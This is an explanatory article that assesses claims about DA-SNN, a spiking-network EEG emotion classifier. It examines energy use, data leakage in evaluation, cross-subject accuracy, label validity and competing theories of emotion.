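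Counting the energy used to move data makes the comparison much closer. In a chip made of many connected cores, each spike needs an address showing where it came from. In the model, moving a spike takes 3 picojoules, and moving one bit of a steady stream of ordinary numbers takes 0.25. At 0.35 spikes per neuron, moving the spikes takes an average of 1.05 picojoules per neuron, which is more than the 0.75 needed for a three-bit number but less than the 2 needed for an eight-bit number.

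Counting the energy used by both memory and arithmetic, Yan and colleagues found that a spiking network with five time steps saves energy only if fewer than 5.7% of its neurons fire at each step, or about 0.29 spikes per neuron over all five. They also applied their model to activity from real image networks. With three time steps, the spiking version of one network used 1% less energy than the conventional version on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but with seven it used 2.2 times as much.

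Single-spike coding limits the number of spikes but does not guarantee an energy saving. *Matterhorn* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) modelled large language networks and put the break-even point at about 0.35 spikes per neuron, almost exactly DA-SNN's rate. With standard single-spike coding, its network produced about 0.60 spikes per neuron and used 64% more energy than the four-bit conventional network it was converted from. The code reserved silence, which uses the least energy, for a rare extreme value. When silence instead represented the most common value and its close neighbours, the rate fell to 0.26 and energy use fell to 33% below the conventional network's.

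DA-SNN may already have this advantage, because its weakest features can stay silent and its gate makes weak features more common. Its weights could also fit in the Zynq-7020's on-chip memory, close to the arithmetic, so moving data should use less energy than it does between the cores of a large chip. DA-SNN's break-even point could therefore be higher than 0.35.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) simulated spiking and conventional accelerators with similar processing elements and the same clock speed. The spiking one used 2.6 to 2.7 times less energy with 16 time steps and 4.3 to 4.5 times less with four. *Latency Coding for Efficient and Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), which encodes values in spike times, estimates an eightfold saving on a harder set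 of photographs, but it bases that estimate on operation counts. *STEP* (2025) found that a spiking network's small advantage over a quantised one became a disadvantage when the calculation included memory access. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* treats its spike counts as a partial measure because updating neurons can use energy even when they do not fire.

None of these comparisons gives an energy saving close to fortyfold. Compared with a small quantised network given the same inputs, DA-SNN would probably cut energy use by less than a factor of ten, and it might not cut it at all if the chip's idle power were high.

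### Where microseconds and microjoules matter

Very short delays are more useful when a device has to act on brain activity as it happens. Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease and other conditions by sending electrical pulses through implanted electrodes. Most systems follow fixed settings, but a closed-loop system adjusts the pulses to the patient's brain activity. Luterbacher reports that LogSync tracked brain rhythms in rats and triggered stimulation at chosen points in each cycle.

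A rhythm of 40 cycles per second repeats every 25 milliseconds. A five-millisecond delay would shift a pulse by a fifth of a cycle, while an 18-microsecond delay would shift it by less than a thousandth. DA-SNN could not time pulses to the rhythm in its present form because power spectral entropy discards a wave's position in its cycle, but a similar circuit with different features might be able to.

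Designers can also slow a fast circuit to save energy. At one classification a second, DA-SNN could run thousands of times more slowly without the wearer noticing. Slower circuits can often work at a lower voltage, and reducing the voltage by 30% roughly halves the switching energy. Designers have to balance this saving against the extra energy lost to leakage during a longer run.

Some devices need many more classifications. In *Wearable Epilepsy Seizure Detection on FPGA With Spiking Neural Networks*, Busia, Leone and colleagues (2025) developed a spiking detector for continuous monitoring. With half-second windows that overlap by half, a seizure detector makes four decisions a second. At that rate, inference alone would drain the 100 milliamp-hour battery in 36 days with EEGNet and in four years with DA-SNN.

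Implants benefit most from low energy use, because their heat can damage tissue and replacing a battery may require surgery. Zhou and Basu (2025) write in *An energy-efficient spiking neural network with continuous learning* that the number of neurons implants record simultaneously is rising exponentially. They argue that decoding the signals inside the implant is an effective way to compress the data for wireless transmission. Without compression, an implant with 1,000 electrodes, each producing 20,000 ten-bit readings a second, would have to send 200 million bits a second.

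At ten classifications a second, EEGNet would use about 1.06 milliwatts, more than five times LogSync's power budget. DA-SNN would use 27 microwatts, about 13% of that budget. But an implant would need a custom chip with very low leakage to benefit from DA-SNN's lower energy use, since even 33 milliwatts of idle power would be 165 times the budget.

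## How accurate is it, and would it work on a new person?

DA-SNN's best reported accuracy is 96.85%, on the SEED dataset. The network had most likely already trained on other recordings from the same people, so its accuracy on a new wearer would probably be much lower. Neuroscience News gives no scores for the other four datasets and doesn't specify the test design for the SEED score.

### The five datasets

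Hu, Zhao and colleagues, in *A Novel Experiment Setting for Cross-subject Emotion Recognition*, compare four of the datasets. The table adds DREAMER.

| Dataset | People | Material | Electrodes | Labels | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 15, three sessions each | 15 film clips, the same ones in every session | 62 | Positive, neutral, negative | 33% |
| SEED-IV | 15, three sessions each | 72 film clips, 24 new ones per session | 62 | Happy, sad, fearful, neutral | 25% |
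| SEED-V | 16 in the public release, three sessions each | 45 film clips, 15 new ones per session | 62 | Happy, sad, fearful, disgusted, neutral | 20% |
| DEAP | 32, one session | 40 one-minute music videos | 32 | Each viewer's ratings of valence, arousal, dominance and liking | 50% for high or low |
| DREAMER | 23, one session | 18 film clips | 14 | Each viewer's ratings of valence, arousal and dominance | 50% for high or low |

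In the SEED datasets, the researchers labeled each clip when they chose it, so everyone who watches that clip gets the same label. In DEAP and DREAMER, two people who watched the same video can have opposite labels.

The five datasets contain at most 101 different people, and fewer if anyone took part in more than one of the SEED datasets, which Suo, Wang and Li (2026) could not determine in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*. DEAP's participants were all healthy and between 19 and 37 years old, whereas many users of a device for psychiatric monitoring would be older or ill.

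Cohen's kappa, one of the measures that *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends reporting alongside accuracy, corrects for the datasets' different chance levels. When all categories are equally common, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1, an accuracy of 80% becomes 0.75 on SEED-V but only 0.6 on a two-class DEAP task. DA-SNN's 96.85% accuracy on SEED becomes 0.95.

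### The noise tests

DA-SNN is reportedly robust to Gaussian noise, slow drift and muscle artefacts, but Neuroscience News doesn't give the noise levels or how much accuracy fell.

In tests of this kind, researchers usually add artificial noise to clean recordings. For Gaussian noise, a program adds a random number to each voltage reading. For drift it adds a slow wave, and for muscle artefacts it adds bursts of fast activity, either simulated or recorded from real muscles. The signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, states how strong the noise is:

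$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, the noise has a tenth of the signal's power, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. A claim of robustness means little without this ratio, since almost any classifier works when the noise is weak and all of them fail once it is strong enough.

Gaussian noise harms power spectral entropy by making electrodes look alike. Suppose one electrode has powers of 7, 1, 1 and 1 in four frequency bins, and another has 4, 2, 2 and 2. On a scale from 0 to 1, their entropies are 0.68 and 0.96, a difference of 0.28. Noise as strong as the signal adds 2.5 to every bin, which raises the entropies to 0.92 and 0.99 and shrinks the difference to 0.07. With ten time steps, the noise would reduce the gap between the two spikes from almost three steps to less than one.

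The result of a drift test depends on whether the team added the drift before or after filtering. The widely used preprocessed version of DEAP contains only frequencies from 4 to 45 Hz. That filter would remove most drift added before it, whatever the classifier, while drift added afterwards would reach the network. It also removes muscle activity above 45 Hz. SEED's preprocessed recordings keep frequencies up to 75 Hz, so they retain more muscle activity.

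Artificial noise also doesn't reproduce some of the problems a wearable has in use, such as a loose electrode or a headband that slips a centimetre. A noise test also shares any flaw in the accuracy test it builds on. If a network recognises film clips instead of emotions, the noise test measures how well it recognises film clips in noise.

### Three ways to divide the recordings

Suo and colleagues distinguish three ways to test an emotion classifier. Each answers a different question about a wearable.

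| Test | Training data | Test data | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-session | Some clips from one sitting | Other clips from the same sitting | Accuracy just after calibration, with the electrodes still in place |
| Cross-session | One or more sittings | Another sitting with the same person | Accuracy for a known owner who has taken the device off and put it back on |
| Cross-subject | Other people's recordings | A person absent from training | Accuracy straight out of the box |

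Researchers don't agree on which test to use. According to *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025), a review of testing practice, studies on DEAP test on people left out of training more often than studies on DREAMER do. Most cross-subject studies train on everyone except one person, test on that person, and repeat this for each person. Others divide the participants once into fixed training and test groups. One study held back only two of DEAP's 32 participants, so its score depends heavily on who those two were.

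A cross-session test is also easier on SEED than on SEED-IV or SEED-V. SEED's participants watched the same 15 clips in all three sessions, so a network tested on the third session has already been trained on the person's responses to those clips. SEED-IV and SEED-V used new clips in each session.

In all three tests, each viewing of a clip is entirely in either the training set or the test set. Many studies instead cut every viewing into windows, shuffle all the windows and put a random share of them in the test set.

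### How a network can score by recognising the clip

SEED's film clips last about four minutes, so one viewing gives about 240 one-second windows, all with the same label. If a random 80% of windows go to training and the rest to testing, each viewing contributes about 192 windows to the training set and 48 to the test set. Each test window then has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set.

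Overlapping windows make the problem worse. When each window shares half its readings with the one before and half with the one after, both of a test window's neighbours are in the training set 64% of the time. In those cases, the network has already trained on every voltage reading in the test window.

Even when neighbouring windows don't overlap, they resemble each other for reasons unrelated to emotion. *CoupleFlow* (2026), a paper on using EEG to determine which of two speakers a person is listening to, lists the electrodes' electrical contact, slow drifts, posture and gaze. These change little during one recording but differ between recordings, so together they can identify which viewing a window came from. Power spectral entropy removes some of this information because it ignores the signal's overall strength, but it keeps the rest because a tense neck or a poorly attached electrode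 also changes the shape of the spectrum.

A network can exploit this by learning which viewing a window belongs to and then giving that viewing's label. Suppose it identifies the viewing correctly in 95% of test windows and guesses among three emotions in the other 5%. Its accuracy would be

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 96.7\%$$

The network would not have learned to recognize emotion, so its accuracy on a clip it had never seen would fall to 33%. Researchers call this problem data leakage, because information about the test set has entered training.

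*Trial-Consistent Learning Improves Reliability in EEG Emotion Classification* explains that the windows from one clip are repeated measurements of one event, although standard methods treat them as independent examples. A session of SEED contains about 3,600 one-second windows but only 15 labelled events. *EEG based Emotion Recognition*, a 2022 tutorial, warned of the same leak with the example of a 60-second clip cut into 15 segments.

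### How large the effect is

The clearest measurement comes from *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025), which used data from DEAP and from a watermelon. Khan, Sweet and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier to tell high valence from low by the power in five frequency bands. They trained and tested it separately on each person, cutting the one-minute clips into more and more segments.

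| Segments per clip | Accuracy with segments shuffled | Accuracy with whole clips held out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 53% | About 52% |
| 6 | Over 90% | About 52% |
| 60 | Nearly 100% | About 52% |

Both columns use the same classifier, features and people. With whole clips held out, the classifier was barely better than a coin toss, even though it had trained on data from the same person.

Khan and colleagues then put a 64-channel EEG cap on a watermelon and recorded it for over an hour. They cut out 40 one-minute clips and randomly labelled each one high or low. When they shuffled the segments, accuracy again rose as they cut the clips into shorter segments. A watermelon has no brain activity and the labels were random, so the classifier could only have been recognising which minute a segment came from.

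This result casts doubt on the 98% accuracy that Nalwaya and colleagues reported on DREAMER with the same type of classifier. If they shuffled their windows, the classifier could have reached that score just by recognizing the clips.

The mistake is common. Khan and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on DEAP, chosen mainly by citation count, and judged that 58 had divided clips between training and test sets. Only eight papers linked to accessible code, so the reviewers relied mostly on the papers' descriptions and may have misjudged some.

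Leakage can also come from choices a team makes before or after training. The next table shows the same study's results when the team used the test data to choose features or classifier settings.

| Data | Choice | Correct method | Using the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEAP, valence | Features | 62.2% | 77.4% |
| DEAP, valence | Settings | 62.5% | 84.4% |
| Watermelon | Settings | 50.5% | 77.6% |

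DA-SNN's feature gate could leak information from the test recordings unless the team trained it only on the training recordings. If the team used all the recordings to choose which electrodes or bands to keep, DA-SNN's measured accuracy would be too high, even with whole clips held out.

The size of the effect varies with the task and the classifier. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics* examined EEG from 74 people doing a memory task. One classifier's accuracy shifted by up to 30.4%, and another's by up to 12.7%, depending on whether the split between training and test data kept each recording block whole. A bad split can therefore change which classifier appears most accurate, so DA-SNN's accuracy lead over its competitors also depends on the split.

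### Choosing the best moment to stop

A score can be too high even when no clip appears in both the training and test data. Researchers typically save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data. If they test all the checkpoints and report only the best score, they pick a checkpoint that did well partly by chance.

Suo and colleagues measured this on SEED with Dynamic Graph Convolutional Neural Networks, the non-spiking method that learns connections between electrodes. They trained on six clips from a session and set aside two groups of three clips, with one clip per emotion in each group. They picked the best checkpoint using one group and scored it on the other.

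Choosing from 80 checkpoints instead of five raised accuracy by 6.24 percentage points on the clips used for choosing. On the other clips, accuracy fell by 1.24 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

When the team trained the model on one session and tested it on another, some of the accuracy gain remained on clips that had not been used to choose the checkpoint. On SEED, accuracy rose by 4.47 points on those clips, compared with 8.06 points on the clips used to choose it. On SEED-V, the gains were 2.75 and 9.08 points. But choosing the checkpoint required labels from the new session, which a wearable would have only if its owner supplied them.

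Neuroscience News gives DA-SNN's accuracy as "up to" 96.85%, which suggests that this is the best of several results. It may be the result from the best of the five datasets. If it is also the best of many checkpoints, a few percentage points could be due to luck.

### Which test produced 96.85%?

Older results on SEED offer some guidance. *EEG based emotion classification using spiking neural networks* lists several for comparison with its own.

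| System | Test | Accuracy on SEED |
|---|---|---|
| Transductive parameter transfer | Transfer from other people to a new person | 76.31% |
| Deep belief network | Same session, nine clips for training and six for testing | 86.08% |
| 2020 spiking network | 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing | 96.67% |
| DA-SNN | Not stated in the summary | 96.85% |

DA-SNN's score is 20 points above the result for new people and almost identical to the result from an 80/20 split. Methods have improved since 2020, so a careful same-session test that held out whole clips could also have produced this score. A cross-subject test is the least likely explanation, partly because a team that had reached 97% on new people would have good reason to emphasize that.

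The 2020 network's score is the natural benchmark for DA-SNN's. The network calculated the variance of the EEG in windows of one to three seconds, turned the result into spikes and passed them to a block of 1,000 spiking neurons. The paper gives an 80/20 split for SEED but doesn't state whether all the data from a clip or a person stayed on the same side of it. It also describes adjusting the network's settings step by step until the experimental results were best, the practice that added about 22 points in Khan and colleagues' test on DEAP.

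The accelerator's test sets may have been very small. Its 96.67% accuracy on SEED matches 29 correct answers out of 30, and its 86.27% for liking on DEAP matches 44 out of 51. The paper doesn't give these counts, and larger test sets could produce the same percentages. But if the SEED test had 30 examples, one more mistake would have lowered the score to 93.3%.

DA-SNN's lead of 0.18 points would be within the margin of error even in a large test. Holding out six clips from each of SEED's 45 sessions gives 270 test viewings. If these were independent, an accuracy near 97% would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The real uncertainty is larger because the viewings come from 15 people watching the same few clips, so they are not independent.

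### What changes with a new person

The 2020 network was tested on new people in DEAP. It was trained on 20 randomly chosen participants and scored 74% to 80% for arousal, valence and dominance on the other 12. These scores are much better than chance, but they have the same problem with settings as the SEED score.

People's EEG differs for many reasons unrelated to mood, including skull thickness, the folding of the brain's surface and the resting strength of each rhythm. Suppose a feature averages 0.60 when Anna is calm and 0.70 when she is excited. A classifier trained on Anna would put its boundary at 0.65. If Ben's averages are 0.72 and 0.82, the classifier would always classify him as excited. It would be right half the time, even though Ben's response to excitement is as large as Anna's.

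A developer can miss this failure if the validation set, which is used to check progress during training, contains other samples from the training subjects. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) describes tests of this on six datasets, with some subjects reserved for the final test. Accuracy was very high on that kind of validation set but at chance on the reserved subjects. When the validation set contained new subjects instead, its accuracy was at chance from the beginning, so the failure was visible during training.

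Testing on new people can still leak information about the labels, because everyone in these datasets watched the same films. A network can learn how brains generally respond to a particular clip, perhaps to its loud or bright moments, and then recognise that clip in a new person's EEG. In SEED, recognising the clip is enough to get the label right.

Hu and colleagues tested for this on DEAP by dividing its 40 videos into two halves. They trained on 31 people watching one half and tested the remaining person on either the same half or the other one. Accuracy was noticeably higher on the same videos for arousal, but almost unchanged for valence. They attribute the valence result to people's tastes, since a video that excites most viewers may please some and annoy others. Recognising the video therefore doesn't reveal the valence rating.

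They repeated the test on SEED-IV and SEED-V, training on one session and testing new people on another. Accuracy was again generally higher when the training and test clips were the same. The same comparison on SEED showed no difference, but only because all its sessions use the same clips. A cross-subject score on SEED can therefore be too high unless the researchers also use different clips for training and testing.

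People won't be watching these clips in daily life, so Hu and colleagues' stricter test is more relevant to a wearable. If DA-SNN resembles earlier systems, its accuracy on SEED for a new person would probably be in the 70s or 80s, and lower still with new clips. Even these estimates assume that the person is seated and wearing a 62-electrode laboratory cap, and that the system has only three emotions to choose from.

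### Adapting to the wearer without labels

Subtracting each person's average from their feature values would remove the difference between Anna and Ben. Both would then have values of −0.05 and 0.05, so one boundary at zero would work for both. This is a simple form of domain adaptation, which adjusts a classifier to data that differs from its training data, usually without new labels.

It would add almost no memory or computation to the accelerator. With 32 electrodes and four frequency bands, the device would store 128 averages and do 128 subtractions per window.

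Subtracting a person's average works in the laboratory partly because the researchers chose a balanced set of clips. If Ben spends his first day with the device calmly at his desk, his average will be 0.72, his calm value. Subtracting it puts calm at 0, exactly on the boundary, so small fluctuations will switch his classification between calm and excited. An average over several weeks would be more reliable, but it would also gradually shift with a lasting change in mood, and subtracting it would hide the change that a mental health monitor needs to detect.

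More elaborate methods transform the features so that the new person's data overlaps with everyone else's. Hu and colleagues, for example, pooled the training and test recordings and looked for a smaller set of combined features that suited both. Such a method needs a batch of recordings from the new person first, so its score applies to a device that has already collected data from its wearer.

Adaptation can also cause negative transfer, in which knowledge from other people lowers accuracy on the new person. She, Li and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Dual filtration subdomain adaptation network for cross-subject EEG emotion recognition*. For instance, if a method lines up Ben's excited windows with other people's calm ones, the two groups may overlap perfectly while every label is wrong. Without labels from Ben, the device cannot directly detect the error.

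Another approach is to train on more varied people. *A Multi-Teacher Distilling Framework With Data Privacy for EEG Emotion Recognition* describes a chain of networks, each trained on a different EEG dataset and drawing on what the earlier ones learned. Only trained weights pass along the chain, so laboratories would not have to share raw recordings. All the extra training happens before the device reaches its owner. A small accelerator would need to run only the final network, which would have to be small enough to fit on it.

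### Calibrating with labels

The most dependable remedy is to collect labelled recordings from the wearer. One four-minute clip for each of three emotions would take 12 minutes and produce 720 one-second windows. With 128 one-byte features per window, the full set would take up about 92 kilobytes, which fits in the Zynq-7020's 630 kilobytes of block memory.

However, one clip per emotion is too few, because the network could again learn to recognise the three clips instead of the emotions, and there would be no unseen clip to test it on. Three clips per emotion, with one of each kept for testing, would take 36 minutes. The wearer might also have to repeat some of this after refitting the device, because electrode positions and contact change between sessions.

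Training is harder on a small chip than inference. *System-level FPGA validation of a trainable and robust multiplier-free spiking neural network*, the study of short number formats discussed earlier, reports that learning methods often need heavy computation and complex control logic, which makes training on small FPGAs difficult. The self-training FPGA that Jin and colleagues built uses 0.5 millijoules per sample, so 50 passes through 720 windows would take 18 joules, or 1.4% of the energy in a 100 milliamp-hour battery.

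The battery can supply that much energy, but Jin and colleagues' FPGA would draw 25 watts to finish in under a second, far more power than such a small battery can deliver. A wearable would need a slower circuit, or it could send the features to a phone for training and receive new weights in return.

Adapting the network to a new person would take less work if only part of it were retrained. If DA-SNN's last hidden layer had 50 neurons and its output layer had three, retraining the connections between them would change 150 weights. The features and earlier layers would stay as they were, so this would help only if they already captured something useful about the new person.

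A study of drivers suggests that brief calibration can work on neuromorphic hardware. In BrainChip's *Few-Shot Transfer Learning for Individualized Braking Intent Detection on Neuromorphic Hardware*, researchers trained a spiking network on EEG from a group of drivers, moved it to the company's Akida chip and adapted it to each driver with a few more training passes. Accuracy exceeded 90%, and the chip used over 97% less power than an Intel server processor. BrainChip sells the chip, so it has an interest in the result.

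Braking is also much easier to label than emotion. A sensor on the pedal records exactly when a driver brakes, so every drive supplies new labeled examples without extra work. Someone wearing an emotion-reading headband would have to stop and report how they feel, and each answer would label a stretch of minutes at best.

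## Does a correct label mean that an emotion was read?

A correct label means only that the classifier's output matched the answer stored in the dataset. In SEED, where DA-SNN scored 96.85%, that answer describes the film clip, so a network can match it even when the viewer felt something else. When the answer does fit what the viewer felt, the network may still have matched it by detecting electrical activity from the muscles used in smiling.

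### What the labels leave out

Suppose Anna and Ben watch a comedy clip that SEED's researchers chose as "positive". Anna laughs, but Ben has seen the film twice and is bored. SEED labels both recordings "positive", so a classifier that outputs "positive" for Ben is scored as correct, and one that detects his boredom and outputs "neutral" is scored as wrong.

In DEAP and DREAMER, the label would be Ben's own rating, perhaps a 4 out of 9 for valence. Every window of the recording would get that rating, even if he smiled for ten seconds and then lost interest. He also has to work out what he felt and be willing to say so. *A Review on the Role of Affective Stimuli* (2022) cites an experiment in which people were about 2.5 times more likely to favour a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. Participants in *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025) were sometimes unsure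 which emotion a clip was supposed to evoke, and said this affected their ratings.

Experts can also misjudge which emotion a picture will evoke. *Walk the plank!* (El Basbasse, Packheiser and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which some pictures that experts had chosen to frighten people made them angry instead.

A newer dataset has both kinds of label for the same recordings. In *MAD*, Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026) showed 16 film clips to 18 people wearing a 14-electrode headset. Fifty other people had labelled the clips, and the viewers reported their own emotions after each one. The two labels matched in 88.9% of cases.

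A classifier that identified every viewer's reported emotion would therefore match the clip labels only 88.9% of the time. If SEED's viewers disagreed with the clip labels as often, DA-SNN's score of 96.85% would be too high to come from reading their emotions alone. SEED's clips may have evoked the intended emotions more reliably, so this doesn't prove that DA-SNN recognises clips, but a near-perfect score against clip labels is not necessarily a good sign.

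For each set of labels, Guo and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on each person's first ten clips and tested it on the last six.

| Categories | Accuracy with clip labels | Accuracy with viewers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, neutral, negative | 88.8% | 69.3% |
| Happy, sad, fearful, neutral | 90.8% | 40.7% |

They suggest that reports vary more from person to person, which makes them harder to learn. That can't fully explain the 50-point gap. Viewers' reports disagreed with the clip labels in 32 of the 288 viewings (11.1%). Even if all 32 were among the 108 test viewings, the classifier trained on clip labels would have matched the reports at least 61% of the time, far more often than the one trained on the reports. Some of the gap must come from the training, perhaps because viewers reported certain emotions too rarely in the first ten clips.

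### Recognising the film

In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) tested whether three published non-spiking methods (CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST) were recognising the clip, rather than the emotion, in new people's EEG.

The first test was whether the features inside each network could be used to identify the clip. On SEED, a simple classifier given the features from CLISA or DAEST picked the right clip out of 15 for 40% to 44% of the windows from new people. Guessing would give 6.7%, and knowing only the emotion would give 20%, since five clips share each emotion. The features therefore contained information about the particular film.

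To measure how much the methods relied on it, Xu and Plataniotis held out clips as well as people. They also repeated everything with shuffled training labels to see what the procedure would score when there was nothing to learn. These are the results for telling positive from negative clips on FACED, a dataset of 123 people.

| Method | New people, familiar clips | New people, new clips | New people, new clips, shuffled training labels |
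|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

The shuffled scores exceed 50% because each method's best checkpoint was chosen using the test data, the problem that Suo and colleagues measured. On new clips, CLISA and DAEST scored barely above the shuffled baseline, although DAEST had looked like the best of the three on familiar clips. MSHCL kept most of its accuracy, so something in the EEG carried over from one film to another.

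On SEED, CLISA and DAEST each lost about 12 percentage points on new clips, after correction for the shuffled-label effect. The real loss may be larger, because the earlier layers of both networks had already trained on every clip. Xu and Plataniotis tested no spiking networks, but the shortcut comes from SEED's labels, so any network trained on them can use it.

Even MSHCL, which scored 74%, may have detected something other than emotion. Funny clips may share laughter, bright lighting or quick cuts, and the brain responds to all of these whether or not the viewer is amused. *DEAP DIVE* (2025), which compares two sets of labels for DEAP, also leaves open whether felt emotion or the dynamics of the videos drove its predictions.

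### What would an emotion look like in the brain?

The answer depends on what an emotion is, and psychologists disagree about that.

Supporters of basic emotion theory, most famously Paul Ekman, hold that evolution produced a small set of emotions to deal with recurring problems. Danger, for example, triggers fear, which prepares the body to escape and produces a characteristic expression. People can learn to hide the expression, but all humans share the underlying response. On this view, fear should have a recognisable signature across people and situations, and categories such as SEED-V's are the natural ones to look for.

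James Russell's circumplex model instead describes feelings by valence and arousal, the scales that DEAP and DREAMER use. In this model, words such as "fear" and "anger" mark regions of a continuous space. If the model is right, a brain signature should follow the two scales. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so they should be hard for a classifier to separate.

Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs each emotion as it happens, using concepts learned from experience and culture to interpret signals from the body and the surroundings. A racing heart can be part of fear on a cliff edge and of excitement on a roller coaster. Instances of fear vary so much that they need not all share a single pattern. If she is right, the signatures of an emotion will change with the person and the situation.

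Successful classification within one experiment doesn't settle the dispute. Peking University's *Prof. Fang Fang* describes a brain-scanning study that decoded six basic emotions and found more useful information in the connections between brain regions than in activity at individual points. Basic emotion theorists can interpret such patterns as signatures of the emotions. Constructionists reply that a classifier finds whatever pattern best separates the examples it was given, and that this pattern may not match any individual instance of the emotion.

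*Frontal EEG Asymmetry and Middle Line Power Difference in Discrete Emotions* reports EEG differences between a tender film and an amusing one, although the two films evoked emotions similar in both valence and arousal. This result is harder to fit into a model with only those two scales. The difference might reflect a third scale, such as the motivation to approach something, or the content of the films.

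A more informative test would be to train a classifier on EEG from people who feel fear while watching films, then try it on people who feel fear in another setting, such as at a virtual cliff edge. Basic emotion theory predicts that the classifier would mostly still work, while constructionist theory predicts that it often wouldn't. If it often fails, a wearable trained on film clips may not recognize fear in daily life.

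### Frontal alpha asymmetry

The best-known proposed EEG marker of emotion compares alpha rhythms on the two sides of the forehead:

$$\text{asymmetry} = \ln P_{\text{right}} - \ln P_{\text{left}}$$

Here $P$ is alpha power, usually measured at electrodes F4 on the right and F3 on the left. Alpha power tends to fall when the brain area beneath an electrode becomes more active, so a positive value suggests greater activity on the left. If the power is 12 on the right and 10 on the left, the asymmetry is about 0.18.

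Early researchers linked left-sided brain activity to pleasant emotions and right-sided activity to unpleasant ones. Others proposed that the left side reflects the urge to approach and the right side the urge to withdraw. Anger distinguishes the two ideas because it is unpleasant but often makes people approach. *A Review on the Role of Affective Stimuli* reports mixed evidence. In a study of 109 soccer players, brain activity shifted to the left in the group that imagined anger-inducing scenes, but in 37 students who watched an angry film, it shifted to the right.

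The review covered 61 studies of asymmetry during emotional experiences and found no type of material that consistently affected it. Only two of the 18 studies that used images or sounds found a significant effect of the material itself, compared with about half of the 15 video studies. Clenching one hand or changing seating position can also alter the asymmetry.

Strong emotion in a realistic setting may give clearer results. El Basbasse and colleagues published their hypotheses in advance, then had 75 people walk along a virtual plank, either at street level or 80 storeys up. Brain activity shifted to the right at the greater height. The same people showed no significant asymmetry when they looked at standard unpleasant pictures. This suggests that some laboratory material is too weak, although people also stand and move differently when they are afraid of falling, which could have contributed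 to the shift.

FORRT's *Emotional stress regulation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, summarises a less encouraging result from Bischoff's (2024) attempt to replicate a stress experiment. Participants' cortisol, heart rate, blood pressure and ratings of stress all rose, but the asymmetry did not shift.

Asymmetry has done worst as a marker of lasting traits and illness. *Depression, anxiety, and resting frontal EEG asymmetry* (2006), a meta-analysis, found moderate effects for both conditions. Shorter recordings gave larger effects in adults, which is odd, since a longer recording should measure a stable trait more reliably. Later and larger analyses found little or nothing:

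- *Frontal alpha asymmetry as a diagnostic marker in depression* (2017) covered 16 studies with 1,883 depressed people and 2,161 controls. After excluding some studies because results varied too widely, it found a difference of −0.007 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from −0.090 to 0.075. Even at the edge of that range, asymmetry would pick the depressed person out of a random pair only about 52.5% of the time.
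- Kołodziej, Magnuski and colleagues (2021), in *No relationship between frontal alpha asymmetry and depressive disorders*, analysed five studies in 270 ways. Thirteen analyses gave significant results, about the number that chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.
- Kuper, Käckenmester and Wacker (2019), in *Resting Frontal EEG Asymmetry and Personality Traits*, pooled 79 samples with 5,700 people. Asymmetry explained less than 0.4% of the variation in extraversion and neuroticism, equivalent to a correlation below about 0.06.

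These results matter most for psychiatric monitoring because they concern people at rest, not momentary reactions. They also test only one measure, while a classifier can combine many weak ones. DA-SNN may not use this asymmetry. If the team calculates entropy within each band, doubling alpha power at F3 would change the asymmetry but not the alpha entropy.

### Brain activity or facial muscles?

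High-frequency EEG is another candidate. *High-Frequency Electroencephalographic Activity in Left Temporal Area Is Associated with Pleasant Emotion* reports stronger fast activity over the left side of the head during pleasant clips. But jaw-clenching muscles lie under the temples, and people often smile at pleasant clips, so some of this activity may come from muscles rather than the brain.

Muscle signals can overwhelm the brain's contribution to the beta and gamma bands. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an expert review, reports that muscle signals are 10 to 200 times the size of EEG between 20 and 100 Hz, especially at electrodes on the sides of the head. Muscle signals also vary with emotion. According to *Crosstalk in Facial EMG and Its Reduction Using ICA*, the smiling muscle becomes more active as people's feelings become more pleasant, and the frowning muscle becomes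 more active as they become less pleasant.

Power spectral entropy does little to prevent muscle activity from affecting the classification. If muscle activity had ten times the brain's power and were spread evenly across the gamma band, it would push that band's entropy almost to its maximum, and the feature would mainly reflect whether the muscle was tense.

DA-SNN's reported robustness to muscle artefacts doesn't rule out that it uses muscle signals to predict the label. Noise that researchers add at random is unrelated to the label, so a network becomes more accurate by ignoring it. But muscle activity from a real smile during a funny clip helps predict the label, so training encourages the network to use it.

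Researchers filmed viewers' faces while recording 32-channel EEG. Past facial movement helped predict the EEG in 54% of their tests, and past EEG helped predict facial movement in 28%. The EEG features most useful for estimating valence largely overlapped with those that facial movement affected. Facial movement alone tracked valence better than EEG did, with average correlations of 0.48 and about 0.25, and adding EEG didn't improve the result. The comparison favoured the face because observers had rated valence from the viewers' expressions.

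The same experiment also gave some support to the brain explanation. Thirteen people showed no clear expression during a scene from *Love Actually*, yet the group's average valence, estimated from EEG, followed the scene's emotional high points. But they may have tensed muscles too slightly for the camera to detect.

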